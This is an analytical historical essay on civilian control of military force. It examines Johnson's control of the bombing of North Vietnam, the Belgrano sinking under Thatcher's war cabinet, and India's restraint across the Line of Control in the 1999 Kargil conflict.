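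By May 1967 McNamara wanted to stop bombing the Hanoi region and concentrate on the south of the country. Senator John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat who favoured heavier bombing, held hearings on the air war from 9 to 29 August. According to the list of witnesses at Clemson University, Sharp testified first, then Wheeler and other senior officers, and then McNamara. The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee reported on 31 August that civilian controls had "shackled the true potential of airpower".

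Johnson had started to give way before anyone testified. According to a New York Times report reprinted in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *RIPPLE SALVO… #525*, he released a new group of targets on the night of 8 August, apparently in response to pressure from Congress. The heading "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation" in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, suggests the same explanation. In October Johnson finally allowed an attack on Phuc Yen, the main fighter base, which the Chiefs had requested repeatedly. Because he had made himself responsible for each target, his critics could also blame him for the ones he refused.

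### Whether political limits lost the air war

Parks was sure that Rolling Thunder would have ended well for the United States if civilians had sought proper advice on the law of war and followed it. The historian Mark Clodfelter disagreed in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), arguing that bombing did not suit the war, although he accepted that Johnson's controls had weakened the campaign. Until 1968 the communists in the South fought mainly as guerrillas and needed few supplies. Air commanders were also wrong to think that destroying industry would break the North's ability and will to fight. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape argued that bombing coerces an enemy by making its military strategy unworkable, which it could hardly do to a guerrilla strategy.

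Thompson cites an American estimate that communist forces in the South needed only 15 tons of supplies a day from North Vietnam, which was importing roughly 5,800 tons a day. Even if bombing had stopped 99 per cent of those imports, the remainder would have been almost four times what the southern forces needed. A major offensive required much more, and the North tried to move about 60,000 tons through Laos in the dry season of 1967–68. But it could still hide its trucks under the jungle and by driving at night.

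The oil campaign is the airmen's best evidence that Johnson's control of targets hurt the bombing. They had asked to bomb the big storage tanks from the beginning, but Johnson's delay ruined the attack because North Vietnam had time to spread its petrol around the country in drums and small underground tanks. An earlier raid might not have stopped the trucks for long, though, because tankers could still have unloaded at Haiphong unless Johnson also closed the port.

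Advocates of heavier bombing also point to 1972, when Richard Nixon mined the ports and sent B-52 bombers against targets close to Hanoi. Thompson credits that year's bombing with a dramatic but temporary effect. But by then North Vietnam had invaded the South with a conventional army that needed large supplies, a condition Pape's theory sets for bombing to work, and American aircraft had laser-guided bombs. In Rolling Thunder, only about half the bombs from an F-105 under heavy fire fell within 500 feet of the aiming point, and cloud covered the Hanoi region for about six months a year. Johnson's limits made the campaign slower and more dangerous for aircrews, but they do not by themselves explain why it failed.

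In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), the army officer and historian H. R. McMaster accused Johnson and McNamara of deceiving Congress and the public, and the Chiefs of going along with a strategy they did not believe in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chairmen in Crisis*, which cites him, accepts that the chairman must have been partly responsible for the failure to give effective advice. John McConnell, whom Johnson chose to lead the Air Force in 1965, fits McMaster's description. He favoured attacking the 94 targets with B-52s but put up little resistance when Johnson overruled him. Asked in July 1965 about sending more troops, he said only that with heavier bombing as well, the United States could "do better than we're doing".

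### The Weinberger tests and the Gulf War

Many Americans nevertheless blamed civilian interference for the defeat. Ronald Reagan promised in his 1980 campaign never to make the armed forces fight under such restrictions. In November 1984 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, set out six tests for sending troops into combat:

- A vital interest of the United States or its allies is at stake.
- The government commits enough force and clearly intends to win.
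- It has defined its political and military objectives.
- It keeps reassessing whether the forces suit the objectives.
- It can reasonably expect the support of the public and Congress.
- It has no other means left.

In his second test, Weinberger rejected gradualism. But he was mainly concerned with when to start a war, and none of his tests covers who should choose the targets.

In the 1991 war against Iraq, President George H. W. Bush left most decisions about bombing targets to his commanders. Drake's *Rules of Defeat* contrasts the round-the-clock attacks on bridges and command posts in Baghdad with the period of more than a year when fighters could not bomb military targets in Hanoi and Haiphong. Political limits returned after American bombs killed hundreds of civilians in a Baghdad shelter on 13 February, and senior commanders sharply reduced attacks on the city. Bush could be less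 strict than Johnson because no great power was likely to fight for Iraq as China might have fought for North Vietnam.

### False reports

Leaders who set strict rules depend on subordinates to report violations. On 2 June 1967 an F-105 pilot strafed the Soviet ship *Turkestan* in a North Vietnamese port and killed a crewman. His acting wing commander, Colonel Jacksel Broughton, destroyed the gun-camera film. Sharp told Washington that the Soviet complaint had little substance, Johnson's advisers told him that the United States was not responsible, and the State Department told Moscow that no American aircraft had attacked a ship. Two weeks later the Soviet ambassador said that the *Turkestan* had docked with an unexploded American round on board, and Washington had to apologise. Everyone above Broughton who passed on the false denial may have believed it.

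General John Lavelle commanded the Seventh Air Force in 1971 and early 1972, after Johnson's successor had kept the bombing halt in place. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* explains that aircraft escorting reconnaissance flights could attack only if the enemy fired at them or tracked them with radar. Such attacks were called "protective reaction". According to the magazine, the Air Force later said that Lavelle had ordered unauthorised raids under that label in 28 cases, and that crews' reports had concealed what happened.

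A sergeant exposed the practice in a letter to a senator. According to WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012), he wrote that his unit had been reporting enemy fire "whether they have or not". Lavelle admitted that the reports were false but said his staff had misunderstood him. He lost his command, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to keep him on the retired list two ranks lower, as a major general, according to NDU Press (2026).

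White House tapes later changed the understanding of Lavelle's case. The Los Angeles Times article *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (2010) reports that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, decided in early 1972 to allow more strikes without telling Congress or the public. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary at the time, wrote in 2007 that he had told Lavelle to interpret the rules liberally. Clodfelter concludes in *Violating Reality* that Nixon had authorised many of the raids and that Lavelle should have his rank restored. Lavelle is therefore a poor example of a general defying his president. The false reports still show how easily airmen could evade the written rules, because only the people who had to justify an attack knew whether a missile crew had fired first.

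### Time, information and attention

Honest reports could also mislead Johnson, because the situation in North Vietnam changed quickly. After a missile shot down an American aircraft for the first time in July 1965, he met his advisers and approved an attack on two launch sites. McNamara recommended that fighters fly in low, where the missiles could not hit them. The next day 54 F-105s flew in below 500 feet, as Washington had instructed, and found a dummy missile surrounded by guns. The Air Force lost six aircraft, two of them in a collision on the way home. Washington later required photographs showing that a site was occupied before pilots could attack it, although a missile battalion could relocate within a few hours.

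The target lists became less informative as officers learned what Johnson would refuse. The Chiefs often left out targets they did not expect him to approve, to give more weight to the others they proposed. Wheeler thought closing Haiphong was essential but avoided saying so too often. Johnson was choosing from lists already shaped by officers' guesses about what he would approve, and he could easily have mistaken them for the military's full advice.

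Johnson's lunches dealt more readily with which targets to bomb than with whether bombing the North was worth continuing. In November 1966, 20 months into the campaign, he approved a plan for a small group of senior officials to meet on Thursdays over drinks at the State Department and discuss the war's main problems. The group did not officially exist, and its members called it the "No Committee". When Johnson wanted a review of the bombing two months later, his national security adviser gave the job to this group.

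## Thatcher's war cabinet and the sinking of the General Belgrano, 1982

Just before 8 p.m. London time on 2 May 1982, the British submarine HMS *Conqueror* torpedoed the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in the South Atlantic, killing 323 of its crew. About seven hours earlier, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and a few colleagues had changed a rule of engagement to allow the attack. Thatcher's ministers decided what kinds of ship British forces could attack and where, and left the rest to the Navy, whereas Johnson had tried to control the bombing of North Vietnam by choosing targets.

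Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, on 2 April. Britain sent a naval task force to recover them, and the force took most of the month to arrive.

### The war cabinet and its admiral

Thatcher ran the war through a committee of five ministers: herself; Willie Whitelaw, the home secretary; Francis Pym, the foreign secretary; John Nott, the defence secretary; and Cecil Parkinson, who chaired the Conservative Party. In *Memoir of the Falklands War*, written privately in 1983, Thatcher (2015) says that the former prime minister Harold Macmillan advised her to keep the group small and leave economics out of it. Michael Havers, the attorney general, soon joined the committee because its members constantly had to ask what counted as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter.

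Admiral Terence Lewin, the Chief of the Defence Staff, linked the ministers to the fleet's command. According to a history by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, he briefed Thatcher daily and passed the ministers' intentions to Admiral John Fieldhouse, who commanded the fleet from Northwood, near London. Lewin and the service chiefs generally answered ministers' questions without volunteering opinions.

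Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward led the task force at sea, but he did not command the submarines. Fieldhouse's official despatch, printed in the London Gazette, places them under Vice Admiral Peter Herbert at Northwood. If Woodward wanted a new rule of engagement for a submarine, his request had to go through Northwood to Lewin and the ministers, and the answer had to come back the same way.

Ministers selected the rules for each operation from a catalogue the Navy kept. Officers did not always ask for more freedom. Omand wrote in *Falklands*, a minute from Nott's office, that Lewin wanted to leave Argentine naval auxiliaries off the list of ships that British forces could attack, and that ministers agreed.

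### The exclusion zone and the warning of 23 April

Ministers argued on 7 April over whether to declare an exclusion zone around the islands. Pym feared it would upset the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who was about to arrive in London to mediate. Nott wanted the zone, and the others sided with him. In her memoir, Thatcher calls this "a pattern to be repeated many times".

The zone took effect on 12 April, when the first submarine was there to enforce it. It had a radius of 200 nautical miles (370 km) and was meant to stop Argentina from reinforcing its garrison by sea. In a written answer (Hansard, 1984), Thatcher told Parliament that this size gave submarines enough room without being excessive. On 30 April Britain replaced it with a total exclusion zone, which covered aircraft as well as ships.

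Britain had also said it might act outside the zone. On 23 April it warned Argentina, through the Swiss embassy in Buenos Aires, that it would respond to any approach by Argentine warships or aircraft that "could amount to a threat to interfere with the mission of British Forces". It reported the warning to the United Nations the next day.

Lewin then asked Nott to let submarines attack the aircraft carrier *Veinticinco de Mayo* outside the zone. The fleet's commanders preferred a submarine because they thought it could disable the carrier with fewer deaths than a combined attack by ships and aircraft. Ministers agreed on 30 April, provided the carrier was south of 35 degrees latitude and outside Argentina's 12-mile territorial waters.

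### The Argentine plan of attack

The British had known since about 25 April, from a GCHQ intercept, that the Argentine navy planned to attack from several directions. On 1 May British aircraft bombed the airfield at Port Stanley, the capital of the Falklands, and an Argentine patrol aircraft reported British ships apparently preparing to land troops. Vice Admiral Juan Lombardo ordered his fleet to attack. Aircraft from the Argentine carrier would strike from the north at first light, and three small warships would then attack damaged British ships. The *Belgrano* and two destroyers armed with Exocet anti-ship missiles would go south of the Burdwood Bank, a shallow area south of the islands, and look for British ships there.

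*Conqueror* had found the cruiser refuelling at about 2 p.m. London time that day. The submarine tried to report the cruiser's position, but the transmission failed. It followed the group through the night.

The carrier's attack never took place. The ship had six serviceable Skyhawk bombers, and its intelligence officer expected four to reach the target and two to return. There was also too little wind to launch them with a useful load. GCHQ quotes the Skyhawks' leader, Alberto Philippi, as saying that each could have carried one bomb about 80 miles. Rear Admiral Jorge Allara, who commanded the carrier group, postponed the strike and turned the fleet, including the *Belgrano*, west.

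### Woodward's order and the meeting at Chequers

Woodward did not know about the postponement. British submarines had lost track of the Argentine carrier, and he feared that the cruiser would cross the Burdwood Bank, where *Conqueror* could not follow without coming close to the surface. If the Argentine ships escaped, they could approach his own two carriers in the dark, and losing either could end the campaign.

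Early on 2 May, Woodward sent *Conqueror* a signal to attack the *Belgrano* group. He had no authority to give this order, because he did not command the submarine and the rules of engagement did not allow the attack. Herbert's staff saw the signal and did not relay it. According to GCHQ's account, Woodward had expected this and meant to force an urgent decision in London. Unlike MacArthur, who had used the press to put pressure on his government, Woodward applied pressure within the chain of command.

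The war cabinet was already due to meet that Sunday at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* lists a Downing Street record of a conversation there at 12.45 p.m. between Thatcher, Whitelaw, Nott, Parkinson, Havers, Lewin, Fieldhouse and Antony Acland, the head of the Foreign Office. Pym was in America. Fieldhouse described the threat, and Lewin asked for permission to attack. The ministers agreed that British forces could attack any Argentine warship on the same basis as the carrier. The Guardian reported that this took 20 minutes in an ante-room.

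*Conqueror*'s captain, Christopher Wreford-Brown, probably did not seek permission to attack, although the NZ Herald says he did. A defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1984) that Wreford-Brown never asked for a change in the rules, and the request ministers considered came from Woodward.

### Who knew that the cruiser had turned

The cruiser's movements in this table come from a draft letter by Defence Ministry officials, which Campbell and Rentoul published in *All out war* (New Statesman, 1984). The other times come from parliamentary answers, Lewin, Thatcher and the submarine's log.

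| London time, 2 May | *General Belgrano* | British decisions and signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a.m. | Steaming east at 13 knots | *Conqueror* is following |
| 9 a.m. | Reverses course | |
| 12.45 p.m. | | Ministers meet and change the rule |
| 1.30 p.m. | | Northwood sends the change |
| 3 p.m. | Steaming west at 14 knots | Soon afterwards, *Conqueror* receives a garbled copy |
| 3.40 p.m. | | Northwood receives a report that the cruiser is heading west |
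| After 5 p.m. | | *Conqueror* reports that it has understood the change |
| 7.57 p.m. | Steaming west at 11 knots | *Conqueror* fires three torpedoes, and two hit the cruiser |

Ministers changed the rules of engagement almost four hours after the *General Belgrano* had turned away. *Conqueror* reported the cruiser's course to Northwood several times, but according to a ministerial answer in Hansard, there is no evidence that those reports reached ministers.

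Lewin (1984), in The Times, argued that it was right not to tell them. A position report is already out of date when it arrives, so a careful commander draws what Lewin called a "furthest-on circle" around the reported position, with a radius equal to the enemy's top speed multiplied by the time since the sighting. The commander has to allow for the enemy being at the nearest point on the circle. Lewin gave the cruiser's top speed as 30 knots, so after four hours it could be 120 nautical miles away in any direction. It could still have reached British ships that night.

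He also argued that ministers could not have cancelled the attack in time because Wreford-Brown, once he had permission, would begin his approach and could not keep an aerial above the water. His argument is convincing for events after 5 p.m. but less so for the 80 minutes before that. *Conqueror* was then at periscope depth with a damaged radio mast, still trying to get a readable copy of the order, and the ministers had begun a formal meeting at Chequers at 2.45. Someone could have told the ministers about the 3.40 report and asked whether they wanted to reconsider, although the damaged mast might have garbled a cancellation too.

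The war cabinet would probably not have changed its mind, because it knew the Argentine fleet had orders to attack. Lombardo confirmed on British television in 1984 that he had ordered the attack. In 2005 Enrique Molina Pico, a former head of the Argentine navy, wrote that the cruiser's turn away was "only momentary" and that it remained a threat. The *Belgrano*'s captain, Héctor Bonzo, said he had been heading for a waiting position.

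The British government called the ship's course irrelevant. That is a reasonable military judgement, since a ship can turn round in minutes. But the government had used the word "approach" in its warning of 23 April, and ministers would have to defend the attack to their allies. The course therefore mattered politically too, yet officers decided that ministers did not need to know the ship was sailing away.

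It is harder to establish whether the British knew that Allara had recalled the fleet. Campbell and Rentoul wrote that the government and the task force clearly knew of the Argentine signal. GCHQ says that none of this intelligence reached the Navy until after the sinking. GCHQ's account is more detailed, but the agency is judging its own work. In October 1984 an MP asked when Northwood and the war cabinet had learned of the orders to return, and Thatcher refused to comment.

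### The dispute over legality

Neither country had declared war, so Britain relied on its right of self-defence. Campbell and Rentoul argued that this right did not cover attacks on ships outside the exclusion zone that had not attacked anyone. They also reported that Pym and Havers had signed a minute on 1 May telling Thatcher that attacking the Argentine aircraft carrier outside the zone without warning was likely to be illegal.

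Thatcher described the objection more mildly, telling Parliament that Pym had asked in writing whether Argentina needed a further warning. The two descriptions may refer to the same document, since a new warning would have strengthened the legal case. In her memoir, she says ministers thought the notice of 23 April was enough.

I think the government has the better argument on the zone. Britain never promised that ships outside it would be safe, and had said in writing that they might not be. Lewin adds that Bonzo was taking precautions against submarines, presumably because he thought he might be attacked. But the warning left Argentina to guess what would count as a threat, and the zone's boundary was much easier to treat as a limit. Britain did not issue a public warning matching the 2 May change until 7 May.

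### The Peruvian peace proposal

Meanwhile, Fernando Belaúnde, the president of Peru, was promoting a peace plan with Haig's help. According to the NZ Herald, he proposed it 14 hours before the sinking. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, accused Thatcher of ordering the attack to destroy the plan. La Nación's *El "blanco de oportunidad" de Thatcher* (2007) used declassified American cables to argue that she had been looking for a "target of opportunity" for days. The first cable it cites dates from 27 April, before *Conqueror* had found the cruiser. That cable could show that Britain was ready to attack, but not that ministers had the Peruvian plan in mind.

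In *Decision to sink the Belgrano*, Thatcher (1993) wrote that nobody at Chequers knew of the plan. Pym had discussed it with Haig in Washington on 1 and 2 May, but she said it did not reach London until later. Lawrence Freedman, in his 2005 official history of the campaign, also found no evidence that ministers attacked the cruiser to wreck the talks. Lewin added that the Argentine commanders knew about the plan and did not cancel their own orders to attack.

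Campbell and Rentoul did not accept Dalyell's theory either. I think their own criticism is stronger. They argued that the war cabinet had chosen a military solution on 30 April, when it approved an attack on the carrier, and then let Pym fly to Washington without telling the Americans about the decision. Ministers still kept negotiating after the sinking, and the full cabinet reluctantly accepted the Peruvian terms with amendments, but Argentina rejected them.

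The timing still shows a weakness in how ministers made the decision. Pym, the minister most likely to know about new diplomacy and to object to wider rules of engagement, was across the Atlantic.

### The government's account and the Ponting trial

On 4 May 1982, Nott told the House of Commons that a submarine had detected the General Belgrano on the evening of 2 May and that the cruiser had been closing on the task force. Both statements were wrong. Fieldhouse's despatch also gave 2 May as the date of detection. Defence ministers learned the cruiser's precise course in November 1982. Thatcher corrected the date of detection in April 1984 and gave MPs details of the course that autumn. She said the information had been too sensitive to release earlier.

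Leaked papers suggested that officials had other reasons for withholding information. In July 1984 Clive Ponting, a senior Defence Ministry official, sent Dalyell two documents. One was the draft letter giving the cruiser's courses, which Michael Heseltine, Nott's successor, had decided not to send. The other was a minute advising ministers not to give a parliamentary committee a list of changes to the rules of engagement. The list would have revealed that an attack on the carrier had been allowed since 30 April, that the change of 2 May covered all Argentine warships over a large area, and that the matching warning came five days later.

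The government prosecuted Ponting under the Official Secrets Act. He argued that he had served the interests of the state by informing a member of Parliament. The judge told the jury that the interests of the state meant the policy of the government of the day, but the jury acquitted him in February 1985. The verdict concerned what an official may tell Parliament and did not settle whether ministers had been right to allow the attack.

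### What the ministers decided

Because of Woodward's signal, ministers faced the question of whether to allow the attack at once or risk losing track of a cruiser that might sink British ships. They could also have allowed an attack only if the cruiser turned towards the task force, or asked for its latest position first. Lewin later dismissed such a condition as impractical, and there is no sign that anyone proposed one at Chequers. The Guardian reported that many observers in Whitehall suspected the Navy of trying to "bounce" ministers into the decision.

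The rule the war cabinet approved covered a whole class of ships, but its immediate effect was one specific attack. On the morning of 1 May, Northwood had told *Conqueror* to attack as soon as the rules allowed, so once the rule changed, no further decision was needed from London. The submarine's captain, Wreford-Brown, chose the moment, the firing position and the type of torpedo.

This kind of control was fast. Ministers needed about 20 minutes to decide, while Johnson had once taken three months to approve a list of targets. Their decision took up little of the delay that GCHQ criticizes. It complains that *Conqueror* had to wait 25 hours for permission with an enemy in its sights, and that this could have led to hundreds of British deaths. Most of that time passed before Woodward asked for the change, and most of the rest was spent getting a readable signal to the submarine.

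The attack achieved its military purpose, because the Argentine carrier returned to port and Argentina's navy posed no further serious threat. Ministers had to deal with the diplomatic consequences. According to Thatcher, Ireland called for a meeting of the Security Council, Ireland's defence minister described Britain as the aggressor, and West Germany pressed for a ceasefire. Pym later failed to persuade all of Britain's European partners to renew their sanctions against Argentina.

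A few days after the sinking, a British submarine found the carrier in the middle of a large bay on the Argentine coast. The rule allowed an attack outside territorial waters but did not specify whether the whole bay was territorial or only the 12 miles nearest the shore. Thatcher consulted the attorney general and called ministers together that evening. They decided that the submarine could attack, but by then the carrier had moved, and the British never found it again.

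## Restraint and concealment in the Kargil conflict, 1999

On 25 May 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, let the air force attack Pakistani troops who had seized mountain ridges in Indian-held Kashmir. He forbade both the air force and the army to cross the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir between the two countries. Vajpayee kept this limit until the conflict ended on 26 July, whereas Thatcher's ministers had widened their rules as the fighting approached. It is still unclear whether Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had approved his army's operation, or how much he knew about it.

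India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999, while the Pakistani army was already preparing to cross the Line of Control, Vajpayee travelled by bus to Lahore, where he and Sharif signed a declaration meant to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict between them.

### The intrusion

The Indian and Pakistani armies used to abandon their highest posts in winter. In early 1999 General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, sent soldiers of the Northern Light Infantry to occupy heights that the Indians had left. Benjamin Lambeth writes in *Air War at the Top of the World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) that as many as 1,000 men set up a new line about six miles inside Indian territory, overlooking the road that supplied India's forces in Ladakh and on the Siachen Glacier. Ganguly and Warren suggest in *Escalation Risks Rising?* (2025) that Musharraf disliked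 the new friendliness with India and hoped to revive a fading insurgency in Kashmir, although they call his motives murky.

Local shepherds noticed the intruders in early May. Pakistan claimed they were Kashmiri militants acting on their own, and Indian officials had trouble finding out who they were or how many there were. On 15 May air force headquarters was using a figure of about 150, and eight days later the army's estimate was 600 to 800.

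### The air chief and the cabinet

Anil Tipnis, the head of the Indian Air Force, later wrote a detailed account of how the cabinet made its decision, reprinted as The Wire's *25 Years of Kargil*. On 14 May the army's acting chief asked him for armed helicopters. The army thought the services could settle this between themselves because only fighter aircraft needed political approval. Tipnis insisted on going to the government first. He argued that any attack from the air was an escalation, and that Pakistan might respond anywhere along the border. A 1991 agreement also barred armed aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the Line of Control, according to the Indian Defence Review.

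Ganguly and Warren attribute the delay until 25 May to politicians' reluctance to use air power against a nuclear-armed opponent. Tipnis puts much of the blame on the army, which he thinks was too embarrassed to tell ministers how bad things were. The politicians did refuse when the question reached the Cabinet Committee on Security on 18 May. The foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, asked what the enemy intended, and the army had no satisfactory answer. Singh advised against using aircraft until it did, because he thought air attacks would turn the fighting into an international issue.

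Singh gave further reasons in his memoirs, which The Wire quotes. He wrote that the public notices the loss of one aircraft more than the loss of an infantry platoon. The mountains and the Line left pilots only two narrow approaches, so he thought the air force would be flying "virtual suicide missions". Nothing on the ground marks the Line, and a pilot who misjudged it by a few seconds could end up several nautical miles inside Pakistani-held territory. Singh already assumed that the government would not allow crossings, a week before Vajpayee said so.

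Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's principal secretary and national security adviser, summed up the meeting, and Vajpayee nodded. Mishra said there would be no air attacks for now, but ground troops could chase intruders in "hot pursuit" within the area of the fighting.

By 25 May Singh was abroad, and the army chief, General Ved Malik, had returned from a foreign tour and was pressing for air support. Vajpayee told the air force to start the next morning. Tipnis then asked whether his aircraft could cross the Line while attacking targets on the Indian side of it. He recalls that the prime minister straightened in his chair and said, "Please don't cross the LoC. No, no crossing the LoC." According to Greater Kashmir, Tipnis retold the story in 2019 in slightly different words and added that he had never heard Vajpayee speak so firmly.

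Force's *Life in Silos* treats the order as an anomaly because Indian politicians traditionally left operations to the armed forces. The order was still much less intrusive than Johnson's control of the bombing of North Vietnam. Vajpayee did not choose targets and imposed only one limit on his commanders.

### The permission Vajpayee did not give

Tipnis passed on the order but added an exception of his own. Fighters escorting bombers or patrolling along the Line could cross it in hot pursuit if Pakistani aircraft engaged them. He had not asked the cabinet for this because "it was not the right moment", and he thought Vajpayee's earlier approval of hot pursuit on the ground largely covered it.

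This justification was weak because the nod concerned soldiers and came a week before the prime minister refused to let any aircraft cross. The exception made tactical sense. A pilot in a dogfight can hardly watch for a boundary he cannot see, and if he must turn back there, his opponent can escape by crossing it. But the exception meant that the first air battle could have taken Indian fighters over Pakistani-held territory on the authority of an officer whom the prime minister had just told not to allow this.

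No such battle took place, because Pakistan's F-16s usually stayed 10 to 20 miles behind the Line. Air Marshal Vinod Patney, who ran the air campaign, later said he had flown patrols along his whole front to show that he was "angling for an enlarged conflict". In remarks the Indian Defence Review takes from a longer study by Lambeth, he compared this to throwing down a glove that nobody picked up. His patrols may well have helped keep the Pakistani air force away. If they had provoked it, Tipnis's exception would have applied at once, so the cabinet's limit depended partly on Pakistani pilots ignoring an Indian commander's challenge.

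### What the limit cost

The limit made it harder to cut off the intruders' supplies. Tipnis's staff had argued that aircraft do the most damage to depots and supply routes, and many of these were across the Line. Pilots also had to approach and leave their targets in awkward and sometimes unsafe directions. Some Pakistani positions lay in deep ravines where a dive attack worked only if it started across the Line.

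The aircraft losses had other causes. On the second day, a MiG-27's engine failed after its pilot fired rockets outside the permitted limits, and a missile hit a MiG-21 whose pilot had flown low to look for him. On the third day, a missile destroyed a helicopter that carried no decoy flares, killing its crew of four. Tipnis had warned that helicopters would be too vulnerable, but had given way to Malik to preserve relations with the army. Afterwards, the air force withdrew its armed helicopters and kept its fighters 6,000 to 8,000 feet above the ridges. This made the bombing less accurate, but the air force lost no more aircraft to enemy fire.

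The limit probably harmed the infantry most, because they had to attack uphill towards prepared positions and could not go round behind them. D. P. Pandey, an Indian army officer who defends the government's restraint, nevertheless calls these attacks nearly suicidal in *Restraint as a Successful Strategic Tool in Kargil Conflict 1999* (Pandey, 2025). Lambeth counts 527 Indian soldiers killed, and the Indian government's Press Information Bureau now gives 545. Nobody can say how many would have survived a wider campaign, which would have had casualties of its own. Malik told StratNews Global that although troops could not cross the LoC, the army did fire artillery across it.

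From mid-June, Mirage 2000 fighters made the bombing much more effective. On 17 June they wrecked the intruders' main supply camp, which was within reach on the Indian side of the Line of Control. A week later they hit command bunkers on Tiger Hill with laser-guided bombs. The Indian army retook the hill on 4 July after an 11-hour climb and battle.

### Why India stayed on its side

India showed restraint in 1999, although it had sent troops into Pakistan in the wars of 1965 and 1971. Domestic politics does not explain the difference. Vajpayee had lost a confidence vote in April and was leading a caretaker government towards a September election, and by Pandey's account the public and most parties wanted a full-scale war.

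Nuclear weapons are the most obvious difference from the earlier wars. Malik, in *A Hawks Friend and A Doves Dream*, says the restriction was "primarily due to the nuclear weaponisation of the subcontinent". Ganguly and Warren agree that the government feared inadvertent escalation and did not know when Pakistan might use a nuclear weapon. But Malik adds that nobody discussed the nuclear question with military leaders, so his explanation is partly a guess about the ministers' thinking. He also says the ministers set the limit while intelligence reports still described the intruders as mujahideen, irregular Islamic fighters. At that stage they had less reason to invade Pakistan, regardless of its nuclear weapons.

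Pandey explains the restraint in diplomatic terms. He describes a choice between a full war in the plains, where India's army had the advantage; an offensive anywhere along the Line; and reliance on mediation. The army would have accepted an offensive along the Line. The cabinet chose to fight only where the intruders were, hoping to end the sanctions and isolation that had followed the nuclear tests. Brookings' *20 years after Kargil* (2019) summarises a discussion that Brookings India held for the twentieth anniversary. Malik and Vajpayee's former private secretary were among those who agreed that the limit had been a military handicap and a political success. They linked the limit to better relations with Washington and President Bill Clinton's visit in March 2000.

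Good results do not prove that ministers acted to achieve them, and Pandey says nobody could have foreseen some of the most important ones. Singh's worry on 18 May about making the issue international is better evidence of their motives, because it predates the decision. Malik also recalls that India wanted to keep the matter out of the United Nations Security Council.

Arzan Tarapore, a scholar of Indian military strategy, doubts that nuclear deterrence explains the restraint at all. He argues in *Conditional restraint*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that India stayed on its side on the condition that it could clear the heights from there, and might have crossed if its operations had kept failing. The army prepared a large offensive elsewhere along the front in the early weeks, when the fighting was going badly, but never received the order to launch it.

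The best evidence for this is an exchange in early June, which Malik described in The Week's *Ex-Army chief told Vajpayee to avoid disclosing policy of not crossing LoC* (2019). Vajpayee had told an audience in Chennai on 2 June that Indian forces would not cross the Line of Control. Malik asked him not to say so in public again. He told Vajpayee that if the army could not recover all the ground, it would have to cross somewhere else, and he would ask for permission. Vajpayee nodded without speaking. That evening Mishra told a television channel that not crossing the Line "holds good today", and that nobody knew about tomorrow.

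Mishra's remark maintained the threat of a wider war, but he might have said the same if Vajpayee had privately decided never to cross. A nod is weak evidence of what the prime minister would have done, and the report of it comes from the general who wanted permission to cross. Still, the conditional account fits the army's preparations better than the claim that nuclear weapons ruled out crossing. Nuclear danger could have made Vajpayee wait longer for results than he would have in 1971. By mid-June the operations were succeeding, so he never had to choose between crossing the Line and leaving Pakistani troops above the road.

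Malik accepted the limit. In 2021, however, he said the government should have let troops capture some territory along the Line before agreeing to a ceasefire, according to Swarajya.

### What Sharif knew

Earlier Pakistani leaders had turned down similar plans. Pandey writes that General Zia-ul-Haq, the military ruler, saw one in 1987, which his foreign minister called militarily untenable and impossible to justify abroad. Benazir Bhutto, a civilian prime minister, refused twice. Both leaders had enough information to refuse, and it made little difference that Zia was a soldier and Bhutto a civilian.

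Sharif said that he knew nothing of the preparations and learned of the intrusion through an urgent telephone call from Vajpayee. Musharraf replied that the army had briefed Sharif 15 days before Vajpayee's trip to Lahore, according to the encyclopedia article *Kargil War*. Pandey places Sharif's approval earlier, probably in January at army headquarters. In *From Kargil to the Coup* (2018), the Pakistani journalist Nasim Zehra describes a fuller briefing on 17 May, when Indian and Pakistani troops were already fighting.

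These accounts conflict less than they seem. Generals can brief a prime minister on stepping up activity in Kashmir without making clear that regular soldiers will cross the Line and stay there. Musharraf could then say that he had told Sharif, and Sharif could say that he had not known. If so, Sharif formally agreed to a plan he had little control over. This was a more serious version of the problem American presidents had when they approved plans without studying them.

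Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, reports that when Vajpayee telephoned on 24 May, Sharif said the intruders were mujahideen and the Pakistani military had nothing to do with them. If the army had explained the operation to him a week earlier, as Zehra's date implies, he was helping to hide it, which makes his conduct harder to excuse. Sharif and Musharraf both had reasons to slant their accounts afterwards, since each blamed the other for the defeat and Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October.

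### The Blair House meeting

With Pakistan facing defeat in the mountains, Sharif flew to Washington and met Clinton at Blair House on 4 July. Clinton told him bluntly that Pakistan was the aggressor, and Sharif agreed to withdraw.

Bruce Riedel, the White House aide who took notes, wrote in a 2002 account that American intelligence had disturbing evidence that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for possible deployment, and that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew. Sharif seemed taken aback and said that India was probably doing the same, but later denied having ordered any preparations and said he feared for his life at home.

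Musharraf rejected the American claim in his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, saying that Pakistan could not yet deploy nuclear weapons in 1999. He was in a position to know, but he also had strong reason to deny it. The evidence Riedel mentioned has never been made public. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, concludes that leaders on both sides have been more restrained in their nuclear words and actions than most people recognise, and his conclusion is a reason to be cautious about the claim.

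Even if the intelligence was accurate, Clinton could not have learned from it why Pakistan was preparing its missiles. Armies move missiles to threaten an enemy, but also to protect the missiles from attack, and a general may order this without telling the prime minister. Clinton asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, about the purpose of the preparations, but Sharif apparently could not explain it.

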